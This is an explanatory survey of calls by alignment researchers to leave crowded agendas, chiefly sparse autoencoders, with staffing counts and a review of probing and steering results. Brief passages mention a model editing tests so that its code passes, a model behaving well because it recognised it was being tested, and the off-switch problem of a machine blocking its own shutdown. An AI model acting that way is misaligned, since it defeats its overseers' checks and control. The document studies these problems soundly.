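# Public calls by senior researchers to leave crowded alignment agendas

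## What are these calls, and what do they ask people to leave?

In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team that had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a tool for studying what happens inside AI models, announced that it was putting most of that work aside for the time being. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that a much simpler tool had done better on a practical test. They also suspected that the whole field was over-invested in sparse autoencoders.

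Since about 2022, a number of senior AI alignment researchers have used essays, talks and forum comments to call on others to leave one line of work or take up another. "Senior" here means anyone who leads a team, started a line of research or has a long public record in the field. These calls matter most to newcomers, who are choosing a first or second research project and have little experience to guide them. The advice often conflicts, as some researchers steer them toward practical work and others toward theory.

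### The research that the calls are about

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. The problem exists because developers train a modern language model instead of writing its behaviour by hand. They adjust the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until its outputs score well, and then have to find out how it will act in new situations. In a small example of misalignment, a programmer asks a model to fix some code so that it passes its tests, and the model edits the tests instead. Much alignment research starts from the worry that a far more capable system could fail in the same way when people can no longer check its work or stop it.

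Alignment researchers work on different agendas. An agenda is a line of research whose researchers share a method and an idea of how it would reduce risk from AI.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and activations (the numbers it computes while processing a particular input). For example, researchers have found internal signals that track whether a model knows facts about the person or place in a question. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay from the same team, counts this finding among the field's real successes.

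Activations are hard to read directly, because a single number usually plays a part in representing many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. Write x for the list of activations at some point in the model. The SAE learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and for each input it computes strengths f₁, f₂, f₃ such that

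x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant and nearly all of the strengths are zero. Training pushes for a small error in the reconstruction and also for few active features, and these two aims pull against each other. One feature might respond only to regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. Nobody has to name the concepts in advance, which is much of the attraction. It also makes the results hard to judge, since, as Smith and colleagues point out, there is no list of a model's true features to compare them with. Anyone can type a sentence into the website Neuronpedia and look at which features respond, and the match between those features and any crisp description is imperfect.

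A linear probe is a simpler tool, a classifier that looks for one property in a model's activations. To build one for harmful requests, a researcher collects prompts, labels each as harmful or harmless, records the model's activations on them, and fits a weighted sum of those activations that is high for the harmful prompts. The researcher has to know beforehand what to look for and supply the labels, whereas an SAE needs no labels and can find things nobody thought to look for. This difference affects how much a comparison between the two can prove.

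Interpretability researchers also differ in how much they hope to understand. Those pursuing ambitious reverse-engineering want to understand nearly everything a network computes. Those doing pragmatic interpretability start from a concrete safety problem, use whatever method works, and judge the work by measured success on a test task. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a catalogue of the field's agendas, lists probing and steering as the usual tools of the pragmatic approach. Steering means adding or subtracting a direction in a model's activations as it runs, to push its behaviour one way.

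Evaluations test what AI systems can do or tend to do. A test of ability might check whether a model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Tests of tendency are harder to trust. Google DeepMind recounts how Anthropic found this with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, mainly because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. When an interpretability team at Anthropic used steering to weaken that recognition, the rate was roughly 8%.

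Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what goals, agency and reasoning are, independent of any particular AI system. One example is the off-switch problem, which concerns a machine that pursues some goal and that its operators can switch off. If being off ranks lower than being on under that goal, the machine has a reason to block the switch, and if it ranks higher, the machine has a reason to press the switch itself. The problem is to write down a goal that gives the machine neither reason, and that it would also pass on to any successor it built. Much of this work began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. The research needs little computing power, and experiments on today's models rarely settle its questions.

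### How newcomers find a first project

Few universities teach alignment as a subject, and many people enter the field through a series of short programmes. John Wentworth, who works mostly on theory, describes this route in a December 2024 essay, *The Field of AI Alignment*. In his account, the main entry point has been university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Their members are mostly undergraduates in science and engineering. Some go on to a training programme such as MATS or AI Safety Camp, or get a short grant to try a project on their own.

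The programmes run roughly from introductory to advanced, though many people skip some of them. BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses, ARENA teaches the programming, and SPAR offers part-time projects under a supervisor. MATS takes people full-time for a few months and pairs each with an established researcher as a mentor.

A few months is enough for one project, perhaps two. By the end, the newcomer may know whether the experiments worked, but not whether the agenda will make future AI systems safer, because those systems do not exist yet. That is a matter of judgement, and newcomers mostly have to rely on other people's. Many of the calls appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site that newcomers read and where members vote on posts. Wentworth's essay scored over 300 points there, which is evidence that it got attention but little evidence that anyone changed projects.

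Mentors have more direct influence because they help decide which projects are on offer. Neel Nanda leads the DeepMind interpretability team and supervises MATS participants. If he loses interest in SAEs, he will probably offer the people he supervises fewer SAE projects, whether or not his essays convince them.

Employers also influence what newcomers work on. In *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, MATS reported that large AI companies had high demand for experienced "iterators" (strong experimentalists) to clear a backlog of experiments. Small safety organisations wanted iterators too. MATS named academia as a place that values "connectors", strong conceptual thinkers who can link theory with experiment. It found connectors hard to develop because they need long study and a lot of debate. Newcomers may therefore have fewer jobs to choose from if they follow a call toward theory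 rather than experiments.

### Four different claims

Calls that sound alike can rest on claims that need quite different evidence.

The mildest claim is that a technique has more people than it needs. An agenda is crowded in this sense when one more researcher would add less there than elsewhere, even if the agenda is very good. Smith and colleagues made this kind of claim about SAEs. They wrote that they did not think SAEs were useless, and they listed SAE projects they would still like to see. Testing such a claim requires knowing how many people work on the technique and what one more could do there.

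A researcher may instead call for people to leave an agenda because they doubt its goal is achievable. In the December 2025 essay, the Google DeepMind team described near-complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as still far out of reach. A better tool than the SAE would not resolve that doubt unless it brought the goal visibly closer. But the team could not rule out that ambitious work would succeed with more time and money, and it limited its advice to what the marginal interpretability researcher should do.

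Wentworth's complaint covers most of the field. He holds that alignment researchers have drifted toward problems on which progress is easy and away from the ones that decide whether advanced AI goes well. He calls this streetlighting, after the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. On this view, someone who leaves SAEs for another popular agenda has gained nothing. The claim depends on an account of what the hard problem is, and people in the field disagree deeply about that.

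Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, went further in November 2025. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, he calls a safety problem legible when company leaders and governments can easily recognise it as unsolved, and illegible when they cannot. A chatbot that gives out instructions for weapons is a legible problem, while how an AI should handle moral questions that philosophers have not settled is much less legible. Dai claims that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value. If he is right, an agenda could be harmful with only one person working on it. Testing his claim therefore requires evidence about how companies and governments decide when an AI system is ready for release, rather than counts of researchers.

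Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, also thinks that safety work can backfire. He wrote in *What just happened?* (August 2026) that "alignment research" is no longer robustly good for the world under any widely used definition.

### Toward practice, toward theory

Google DeepMind asked interpretability researchers in companies and universities to join it in pragmatic work, and said it was sceptical of long-term bets without clear milestones. The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a similar view in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He thinks alignment needs many rounds of experiments rather than one clever idea, as well as ways of using more computing power to improve honesty, monitoring and adherence to what users intend.

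Ngo gives nearly the opposite advice. He wants research that aims at deep scientific understanding, says he is excited about agent foundations, and tells readers to distrust arguments that some piece of work helps "on the margin". The DeepMind team had made this kind of argument eight months earlier. The two therefore disagree about how to choose a project as well as which one to choose.

Wentworth wants people who can make progress on the core problems, which he thinks takes roughly the ability and training of a physics postdoc. He is addressing people who recruit new researchers more than current researchers. He also says that people other than theorists make progress on hard problems, so "toward theory" describes his position only loosely.

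Some calls fit neither direction. Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, wants methods that give higher confidence in the safety of AI systems far more capable than people. Its founders came from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that applies a branch of mathematical statistics to alignment. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution invites job applications from theorists who want to move quickly and experimentalists who want more rigour. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of a think tank, points away from technical work altogether and toward persuading policymakers.

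The main calls, in order of date:

- July 2022: Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, urges work on the hard core of alignment in *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge*.
- 2023: Leopold Aschenbrenner, not yet a senior figure, calls existing alignment research "very much not on track" in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*.
- December 2024: Wentworth asks the field to recruit people who can tackle its core problems.
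- March 2025: Smith and colleagues suggest that fewer people should work on SAEs.
- November 2025: Dai urges a move from legible problems to illegible ones.
- December 2025: the DeepMind team calls for pragmatic interpretability, and Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, makes the same case as a talk.
- March 2026: Barak argues for repeated experiments at larger scale.
- June 2026: Sequent's founders launch it with the warning that "alignment is not on track", as Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reports.
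- June 2026: Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett point out in *PSA* how few people work directly on aligning superintelligent AI, and decline to say whether that is a mistake.
- August 2026: Ngo calls for deep scientific research by people of high integrity.

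## How crowded are the agendas in question?

Several people have published rough counts of the researchers, papers and grants in each agenda. But whether an agenda is crowded depends on how much one more person would add, which is much harder to find out.

### A large agenda need not be crowded

Take an invented example. Two agendas matter equally, and each produces useful work equal to 10 times the square root of the number of people on it. The first has 80 people and the second has 20. With n people,

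output = 10√n, and the gain from one more person ≈ 5/√n

This gain is about 0.56 units in the first agenda and 1.12 in the second. (These are slopes of the curve; adding one whole person gives 0.56 and 1.10.) A newcomer adds about twice as much by joining the smaller agenda, although the larger one produces about twice as much in total, 89 units against 45. The first agenda is crowded even if all 80 people in it are doing good work.

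The square root represents diminishing returns, because early arrivals take the best projects and later ones choose from what is left. It also implies that an uneven split reduces output less than one might expect. Moving 30 people so that each agenda has 50 raises the combined output from 134 to 141, or about 5%.

The answer depends heavily on the example's assumption that the two agendas are equally important. If each unit of output from the first agenda is worth twice as much, one more person adds the same value to either agenda, and neither is crowded. If it is worth three times as much, the first agenda should have more people even though it already has 80, because under the square-root rule it should have nine times the staff of the second. So Wentworth and Nanda could agree on every headcount and still disagree about which agendas are crowded, because they value the output differently.

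The square root is a guess. If output grew almost in proportion to staff, say as n to the power 0.9, the newcomer would add only about 15% more in the smaller agenda than in the larger one, which is a weak reason to change projects.

Some work also needs a critical mass. Suppose the smaller agenda has 20 people but produces nothing until it has 25, because they need each other to check proofs and train students. One more person then adds nothing alone, and a call to join does good only if five people answer it. In a large agenda, shared tools can also make the next person more productive than the last, at least for a while. After Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, an open set of trained SAEs, in July 2024, newcomers could study SAE features without first having to train an SAE.

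Finally, the example treats people as interchangeable. A strong programmer with no taste for proofs may add a lot to a crowded experimental agenda and nothing to an empty mathematical one.

### Counting papers

The broadest count of papers comes from a public tracker released in July 2026, which covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. A language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers the conferences had accepted since 2019. It sorted them into four classes, including AI safety, and gave each safety paper one of 17 subject labels. It classed 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety. Interpretability was the largest subject, with 657 papers, while dangerous-capability evaluations had 55 and agent foundations had 27.

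Much depends on how the model separated safety papers from those on reliability and explainable AI, which had their own class. Explainable AI is an older field that also tries to explain what models do, and the tracker's makers concede that the boundary with safety is fuzzy. A paper on explaining an image classifier could fall into either class.

Conference papers are also only part of the work. AI control, research on getting useful work safely out of a model that may be trying to sabotage it, had nine conference papers in the whole period. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 22 outputs on control from a single year, because it also includes preprints and blog posts. Agent foundations is probably undercounted too, since its researchers often publish on forums. The 2026 figures also leave out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

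The tracker's makers then looked for links between the papers and a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They could confirm a link for only about 600 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers whose full text they had. For 2026, the figure was 150 of 954. They estimate that they missed around a tenth of the affiliations, far too few to change the conclusion that most conference papers on AI safety come from people outside the programmes and grants that the calls address. If many of those people work on interpretability, a newcomer at MATS may be joining a busier field than the programme's project list suggests. But some of those papers may do little for the problems the callers care about, and useful questions can remain open even in a subject with many papers.

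The number of papers has also become a less reliable measure of the number of researchers. The mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML 2026 received 801 submissions. About 24% had a single author, compared with 9% at the 2024 workshop, and one person was first author on six. The organisers used a detector of AI-written text and found that AI-written papers had become more common, especially among single-author submissions. The tracker does not include workshops, but anyone submitting to the main conferences can use the same AI writing tools.

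### Counting staff

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates staff numbers in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people on half time count as one. McAleese used an AI search tool to find organisations that do technical safety work, then visited their websites to estimate the staff of each. The table lists 70 organisations with a total of 629 FTEs, or 604 excluding organisations that have closed.

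Adding up the rows by label gives 122 FTEs in interpretability, 100 in evaluations and 18 in agent foundations. Ten of the 18 belong to MIRI, which closed its research programme in 2024. Of the other eight, five are at Dovetail Research, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal.

These totals are imprecise because McAleese gives each organisation a single label. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability, although the company also has teams for control, alignment evaluations and overseeing models that are hard for people to check. Without Anthropic, interpretability has 82 FTEs and evaluations is the larger field. Interpretability is larger only if at least 19 of Anthropic's 40 FTEs work on it.

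Other errors have the opposite effect. All 30 of Google DeepMind's FTEs are counted under "miscellaneous", so the interpretability total excludes the team that made the best-known call about SAEs. The UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 FTEs, makes up half of the evaluations total, but some of its researchers work on alignment theory or study models' internals.

A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that the count misses people who work on safety outside safety organisations. The researcher put the centre's own technical staff at about 18 FTEs, compared with 10 in the table, and said that many Chinese groups were missing. McAleese accepted that the figure covers only people at AI safety organisations. The undercount is probably largest for interpretability, because so much of the conference work comes from outside those organisations.

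Even so, labels alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 122 to 8, or about 15 to 1. Under the square-root rule of the invented example, that split would be right if interpretability mattered nearly four times as much as agent foundations. If output grew as n to the power 0.9, interpretability would need to matter only about 1.3 times as much. Many researchers would accept the second figure but reject the first, and they can't determine from headcounts which rule is closer to the truth.

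### Why evaluations look both large and small

The two counts agree that interpretability is large and agent foundations is tiny. They disagree sharply about evaluations.

| Agenda | Conference papers, 2019–2026 | FTEs at active organisations, 2025 (McAleese) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28% of safety papers) | 122 (20% of technical staff) |
| Evaluations | 55 (2%) | 100 (17%) |
| Agent foundations | 27 (1%) | 8 (1%) |

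Part of the reason is that organisations testing models before release often publish the results as reports, or as sections of a developer's documentation. A team can therefore run evaluations all year without submitting anything to NeurIPS. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* notes that OpenAI puts much of its public safety work into "system cards", documents of around 60 pages that accompany its models.

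Differences in labelling explain most of the rest. The conference tracker has separate subjects for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its failures, with 286 papers, and for scheming and deception, with 34. Adding both to the 55 papers on dangerous capabilities gives 375, or 16% of the safety papers. This is very close to the share of staff, but the match is partly a coincidence. Much academic red-teaming involves finding prompts that get round a chatbot's refusals, which has little to do with an evaluation institute's work. Whether evaluations are crowded or neglected therefore depends on which of these activities are counted.

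*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* also includes staffing estimates, which make evaluations look about as large as interpretability. Its 12 entries on evaluations add up to at least 361 FTEs, and its 14 entries on interpretability add up to between 384 and 934. These sums are unreliable as headcounts because the same person can appear under several entries, and the upper figure for interpretability is larger than McAleese's total for the entire technical field.

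The individual ranges are rough too. The compilers spent about two hours on each entry and do not explain how they estimated staffing. The entries for pragmatic interpretability and "other interpretability" list the same ten names and the same range, 30 to 60 FTEs, which looks like one guess used twice. In an early version, the research company AE Studio found that all three papers listed under its own approach had made-up titles, which the compilers then corrected. The compilers had asked 50 researchers to check the sections they knew best, so the ranges are probably informed guesses.

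The estimates depend even more on how the field is defined than on how carefully people are counted. The same review puts more than 500 FTEs "in some sense" on iterative alignment, the routine work of training models to behave as their developers want. That is nearly as many as the 604 people McAleese found across all of technical safety. If this work is included, every other agenda is small by comparison.

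The review gives no staffing figure for agent foundations, but none of the eight neighbouring theory entries has more than ten FTEs. The sources agree that few people work in this area, and counting a few missing organisations would not change that.

### Money

Researchers publish many papers on interpretability, although it seems underfunded when judged by grants alone. For a July 2026 history of the field, one writer collected 79 grants worth $763.6 million in total, sorted them by subject, and compared them with the number of papers that keyword searches found on the preprint server arXiv. Interpretability had received only about $1 million, but it had roughly 37 times as many papers as that sum would predict at the field's average number of papers per dollar.

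The $1 million in grants is far less than total spending on interpretability. It excludes the salaries that Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay their own researchers. The writer also counted venture capital separately, including a $50 million investment in Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. Another $83.6 million of grants had no specific safety subject, and some of that may have gone to interpretability. The factor of 37 therefore mostly reflects which spending is publicly recorded.

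Evaluations had $96.7 million in funding and were close to the field's average. About $76 million of that was for government bodies in Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union. This money was counted entirely as evaluations funding, and some of it came from budgets announced for several years ahead. The £100 million for the British taskforce that became the AI Security Institute was counted as field-building instead. McAleese counts that institute's staff under evaluations, so comparing the two sources would make funding per British evaluator look close to zero.

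Agent foundations had more funding than expected from its number of papers. But a keyword search misses most of the early work, because the phrase hardly appears in arXiv papers before 2024, even though the research is much older.

Better accounts would still not settle how crowded a field is. A field with many papers per dollar might be short of funds, in which case a donor could do a lot there. For a newcomer, though, the same shortage can mean that there are already more trained people than paid posts.

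### How much of interpretability was sparse autoencoders?

All these totals are for interpretability as a whole, but Smith and colleagues were worried about one technique within it, SAEs. The closest figure to a headcount for SAEs is for sparse coding, the family of methods they belong to. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* puts sparse coding at 50 to 100 FTEs and reverse engineering at 100 to 200. *Shallow Review* and McAleese draw the field's boundary in different places, so the sparse coding figure as a share of McAleese's 122 for all of interpretability, 41% to 82%, means very little.

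Nobody seems to have measured what share of mechanistic interpretability work involved sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at its peak, which was probably in 2024. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the researcher who blogs as agarriga recalls that interpretability researchers were very excited about SAEs in 2023 and "especially in 2024". Nanda (2024) called them "a big focus" of recent work in *Sparse Autoencoders*, a talk at a NeurIPS workshop. In early 2025, a LessWrong commenter put the share at 50%, but gave no source and admitted to being an outsider. All three remarks are consistent with SAEs having taken up a large part of the field.

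The review's lists of papers and posts allow a rough check for the year from December 2024 to November 2025. Its 14 interpretability entries contain 202 items, and 44 of them (22%) are under sparse coding, more than under any other entry. The true share of work involving SAEs was probably higher, since other entries, such as the one on steering, also contain papers that use them. Most of that year came after the Google DeepMind team had announced its retreat. The 22% figure is therefore probably a low estimate for a period just past the peak.

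Some of those 44 items are by people who were testing whether SAEs work at all, or showing that they do not. The count does not distinguish critical papers from enthusiastic ones. If the technique was being oversold, critical papers may have been among the most useful work on it, and a newcomer who wrote one would have added a lot even though the agenda looked full.

Overlap between projects would be better evidence of crowding than the number of people. The titles suggest some overlap, since three of the 44 papers deal with using SAEs to remove concepts or knowledge from a model, and at least two deal with whether SAEs trained separately find the same features. One team may well have learned little beyond what another had. But a young field also needs replication, and telling that from wasted effort requires a close reading of the results.

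## Was the warning about sparse autoencoders justified?

Smith and colleagues had good evidence that SAEs were falling short of researchers' hopes. They had much less evidence that too many people were working on SAEs, and they presented that claim as speculation. The claim may still have been right, but it depends on assumptions their experiment did not test.

### How researchers train an SAE

Researchers run a language model on a large amount of text and save its activations at one layer. In Gemma 2 9B, the Google model behind most of the results below, each token (a word or part of a word) produces a list of 3,584 activations at each layer. From this list, x, the SAE computes the feature strengths:

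f = σ(Wx + c)

Here W is a table of weights and c is a constant. The function σ replaces negative values (in some versions, all small values) with zero. Google DeepMind's SAEs for this model have between about 16,000 and 1 million features, far more than there are activations. The strengths then go into the weighted sum of directions given earlier, which produces x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to make this loss as small as possible on average:

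loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared term is the reconstruction error, and the rest is the sparsity penalty. Researchers choose λ, and a larger value leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. Without any penalty, an SAE of this size could copy its input almost perfectly, and researchers would learn nothing from it. Some versions penalize the number of active features instead of the sum of their strengths, and others keep only the strongest few features for each token.

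The features come without names, so researchers usually show a language model the texts that activate a feature most strongly and ask it for a description. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers" as early examples from a very small model.

Researchers had a reason to hope that such features would be the model's own concepts. A language model seems to store many more concepts than its activations have dimensions, by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. Any one passage involves only a few of these concepts. If this picture is right, the shortest accurate description of an activation should use the model's own directions, and the loss favours such descriptions. Some researchers hoped for a complete inventory of a model's concepts, which people could then check for signs of deception. Demonstrations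 encouraged them. For example, Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and turned it up, which made a chatbot keep mentioning the bridge.

But the SAE with the lowest loss does not always find the model's true features. Suppose a model stores "begins with S" and "the word *short*" as two directions of length 1 at right angles, and both have strength 1 when the model processes "short". An SAE with these two features has a penalty of 2λ on that word. If the feature for "short" instead points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the activation by itself, at a strength of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. This second SAE has the lower loss, but its feature for words that begin with S no longer responds to "short". Researchers call this fault feature absorption. Smith and colleagues give it as one reason to doubt that SAEs find a true set of concepts.

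### Detecting harmful intent

Since nobody has a list of a model's true concepts, the DeepMind team tested whether SAEs helped with a practical task, detecting prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. A probe had to flag these prompts whether or not the model complied.

The team expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe uses all the activations, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe that uses only a few SAE features should be less likely to do so, as long as the features stand for real concepts such as danger or violence.

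The team trained its probes on 4,046 examples and set aside 1,014 similar ones for checking. It also built a harder test from 3,850 examples in other datasets, with harmful requests disguised in ways the training set did not contain. Some harmless prompts in this test looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters. The team scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

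The dense linear probe scored 1.0 on the familiar examples and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Probes on a single SAE feature were much worse and could not fit the training set. Probes on about 20 features fit the training set and did well on similar prompts, but they were distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected them to do better.

One possible explanation was that the SAEs had been trained on too little conversation. The team trained them further on chat data, which closed about half the gap to the linear probe. The SAEs also discarded useful information. A linear probe trained on the original SAEs' reconstruction x̂ instead of the activations x scored only about 0.002 lower on prompts similar to its training data, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

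SAEs did help the team clean its data. In an early version of the experiment, a feature for question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected such differences before training the final probes, so the SAEs contributed to the linear probe's score.

Smith and colleagues admit that the result is hard to interpret. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly on this task. The SAEs may also have missed some of the relevant concepts or learned blurred versions of them. Or the accidental patterns may have clear features of their own, so that a sparse probe picks them up as easily as a dense one. The team was no longer sure that an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe. In the comments, one reader suggested that predicting what the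 model will do next, such as whether it will refuse, would be a fairer test. An SAE should find the concepts that the model uses, and these may differ from the ones that the people who labelled the prompts had in mind.

### More tasks and stronger baselines

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Their study is not fully independent of the DeepMind experiment, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both.

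Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes help someone who already has several other kinds of probe and picks the best one for each task on validation data. They measured this person's performance on fresh data with and without SAE probes among the options. An SAE probe was best on the validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on the fresh data. Adding them also brought no average gain when training examples were scarce, one class was much rarer than the other, or many labels were wrong.

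Sparse autoencoders did poorly on unfamiliar data here too. One feature that responded to the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 on French translations of the same prompts.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one biology-related dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues investigated why. When all probes read only the last token of a prompt, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When SAE probes could use the whole prompt, they won on 19.6%. When the baselines (the simpler methods used for comparison) could too, the figure fell to 8.7%. Kantamneni and colleagues give the number of datasets in this test as 60, but the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. Either way, the results rest on few cases, but they show how much a weak baseline can inflate an SAE's apparent success.

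*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering as well as detection on 500 concepts in two Gemma models. In the steering test, a model has to follow an ordinary instruction while including a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answer. A language model then grades the answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which are including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

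| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA, a way of fine-tuning a model that takes little compute, steered far better than SAEs did, and asking the model for the concept worked best. But linear probes, which had done well at detecting harmful intent, steered even worse than SAEs. The SAE detection score also depended heavily on how Wu and colleagues chose the feature. When they used labelled examples instead of the feature's automatic description, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about nine-tenths of the gap to the linear probe. Most of the gap therefore came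 from poor descriptions of the features.

Better feature selection has since improved steering too. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) note in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that a feature that responds to a concept in the input may do little to produce that concept in the output. They kept only features that made the right words more likely. At two layers of the larger Gemma model, these features scored 0.546 and 0.470, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. Selection explains only part of this gain, because the unselected features already scored 0.293 and 0.387 in their set-up. Prompting had scored about 1.07 at both layers.

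Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features with the tags that users put on posts at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. With features chosen this way, SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA but still less well than prompting. They suggest that prompting can be an unfair baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions, though this hardly matters to someone who only wants the model to mention a topic such as baseball.

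### What the team concluded

Smith and colleagues found their own results disheartening but would not have changed direction because of them alone. Nanda repeated this in a discussion on X. The team also based its decision on failures on other tasks, known faults such as absorption, and the shortage of clear successes. The team thought that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods.

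In the post, the team wrote that they "speculate that the interpretability community is somewhat over invested in SAEs". They still kept SAEs as a tool, mainly for exploring puzzling behaviour when nobody yet knows what to look for. They wanted other researchers to study why SAEs fail and how to measure and repair the failures, and they welcomed more efficient ways to train them. They had been encouraged by Matryoshka SAEs, which reduced absorption with a small change to the loss. They wanted much less work on the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, but a newcomer could have followed this advice and still worked on SAEs.

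### Does a disappointing tool have too many people?

A tool can do badly in a comparison and still need more researchers. Smith and colleagues based their argument on what SAEs could be expected to achieve. They reasoned that a large investment made most sense while SAEs might transform the rest of interpretability, and that it became harder to defend as this came to seem less likely.

Under the square-root rule from the earlier invented example, if the value of an agenda's output halves, the right number of people falls to a quarter, for instance from 60 to 15, assuming the number working elsewhere stays the same. If output instead grows as n to the power 0.9, where n is the number of people, the same halving means almost everyone should leave. Bad news about a technique can therefore make its agenda crowded immediately, even if nobody new has joined.

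This works only if the number of people working on SAEs was about right, or already too high, before the bad news. If too few people were working on them in 2024, lower hopes might only have reduced the ideal number to the actual one. Nobody had a reliable count, and Smith and colleagues did not offer one.

The tasks also have to be a fair sample of what SAEs are for. Most of the negative results came from probing, steering and unlearning (removing a model's knowledge of a subject). In all three, the researcher starts by naming a concept, so these tasks make little use of an SAE's ability to find concepts nobody has named.

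Whether the warning was justified also depends on whether more work would have fixed the faults. Smith and colleagues concede that fundamental problems are very hard to tell apart from fixable ones. The best evidence comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, who compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the difference was not statistically significant. This comes close to directly measuring the marginal value of more than a year of new designs, though only for one kind of SAE work and one use. Choosing features more carefully later did much more for steering, which suggests that the trouble was partly what people were working on rather than how many of them there were.

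Finally, researchers who leave need something better to work on. The linear probe already scores 0.999, which leaves little to improve on that task, although the team saw room for using probes to monitor AI systems. The team also planned to compare different versions of a model, study models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason step by step. The post gives no evidence of how much one more person would add in any of these areas.

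The suspicion of over-investment was therefore reasonable for work on designing new SAEs, but less justified for work that used them to explore what a model is doing.

### The replies

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the probing experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. In his view, even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe restricted to a few of those concepts might do no better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary probe.

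Marks also argued that when a strong baseline beats an SAE, the SAE's earlier success was less impressive than it looked, and tasks on which any interpretability method beats the simple alternatives are rarer than people thought. The second point counts against interpretability as a whole. Marks does not count a linear probe used only as a classifier as interpretability, because nobody learns anything about the model from it. If Marks is right, a newcomer who leaves SAEs for another interpretability technique may have misunderstood the result. Arthur Conmy, who worked on the DeepMind experiment, agreed with most of this and had become less hopeful about interpretability in general, but still thought that SAEs were delivering too little for the effort going into them.

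Marks preferred tests in which a person reads the features and uses that understanding. In one of Marks's own projects, a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies had come to rely on gender. The researchers removed the gender-related features without needing labelled examples of gender. Marks acknowledged, in the comments on the post by Smith and colleagues, that simply deleting certain words from the biographies had also worked well. The argument for this use of SAEs still holds, but its best example also faced a strong baseline. Marks also granted that anyone who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts should now be much less hopeful.

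Nanda answered that the size of the gap mattered. An SAE that performed almost as well as the linear probe would have been good enough, whereas a large gap meant that the SAE had failed to find a concept people care about. This is a fair test of SAEs as a practical tool, but a weaker test of whether they describe the model correctly.

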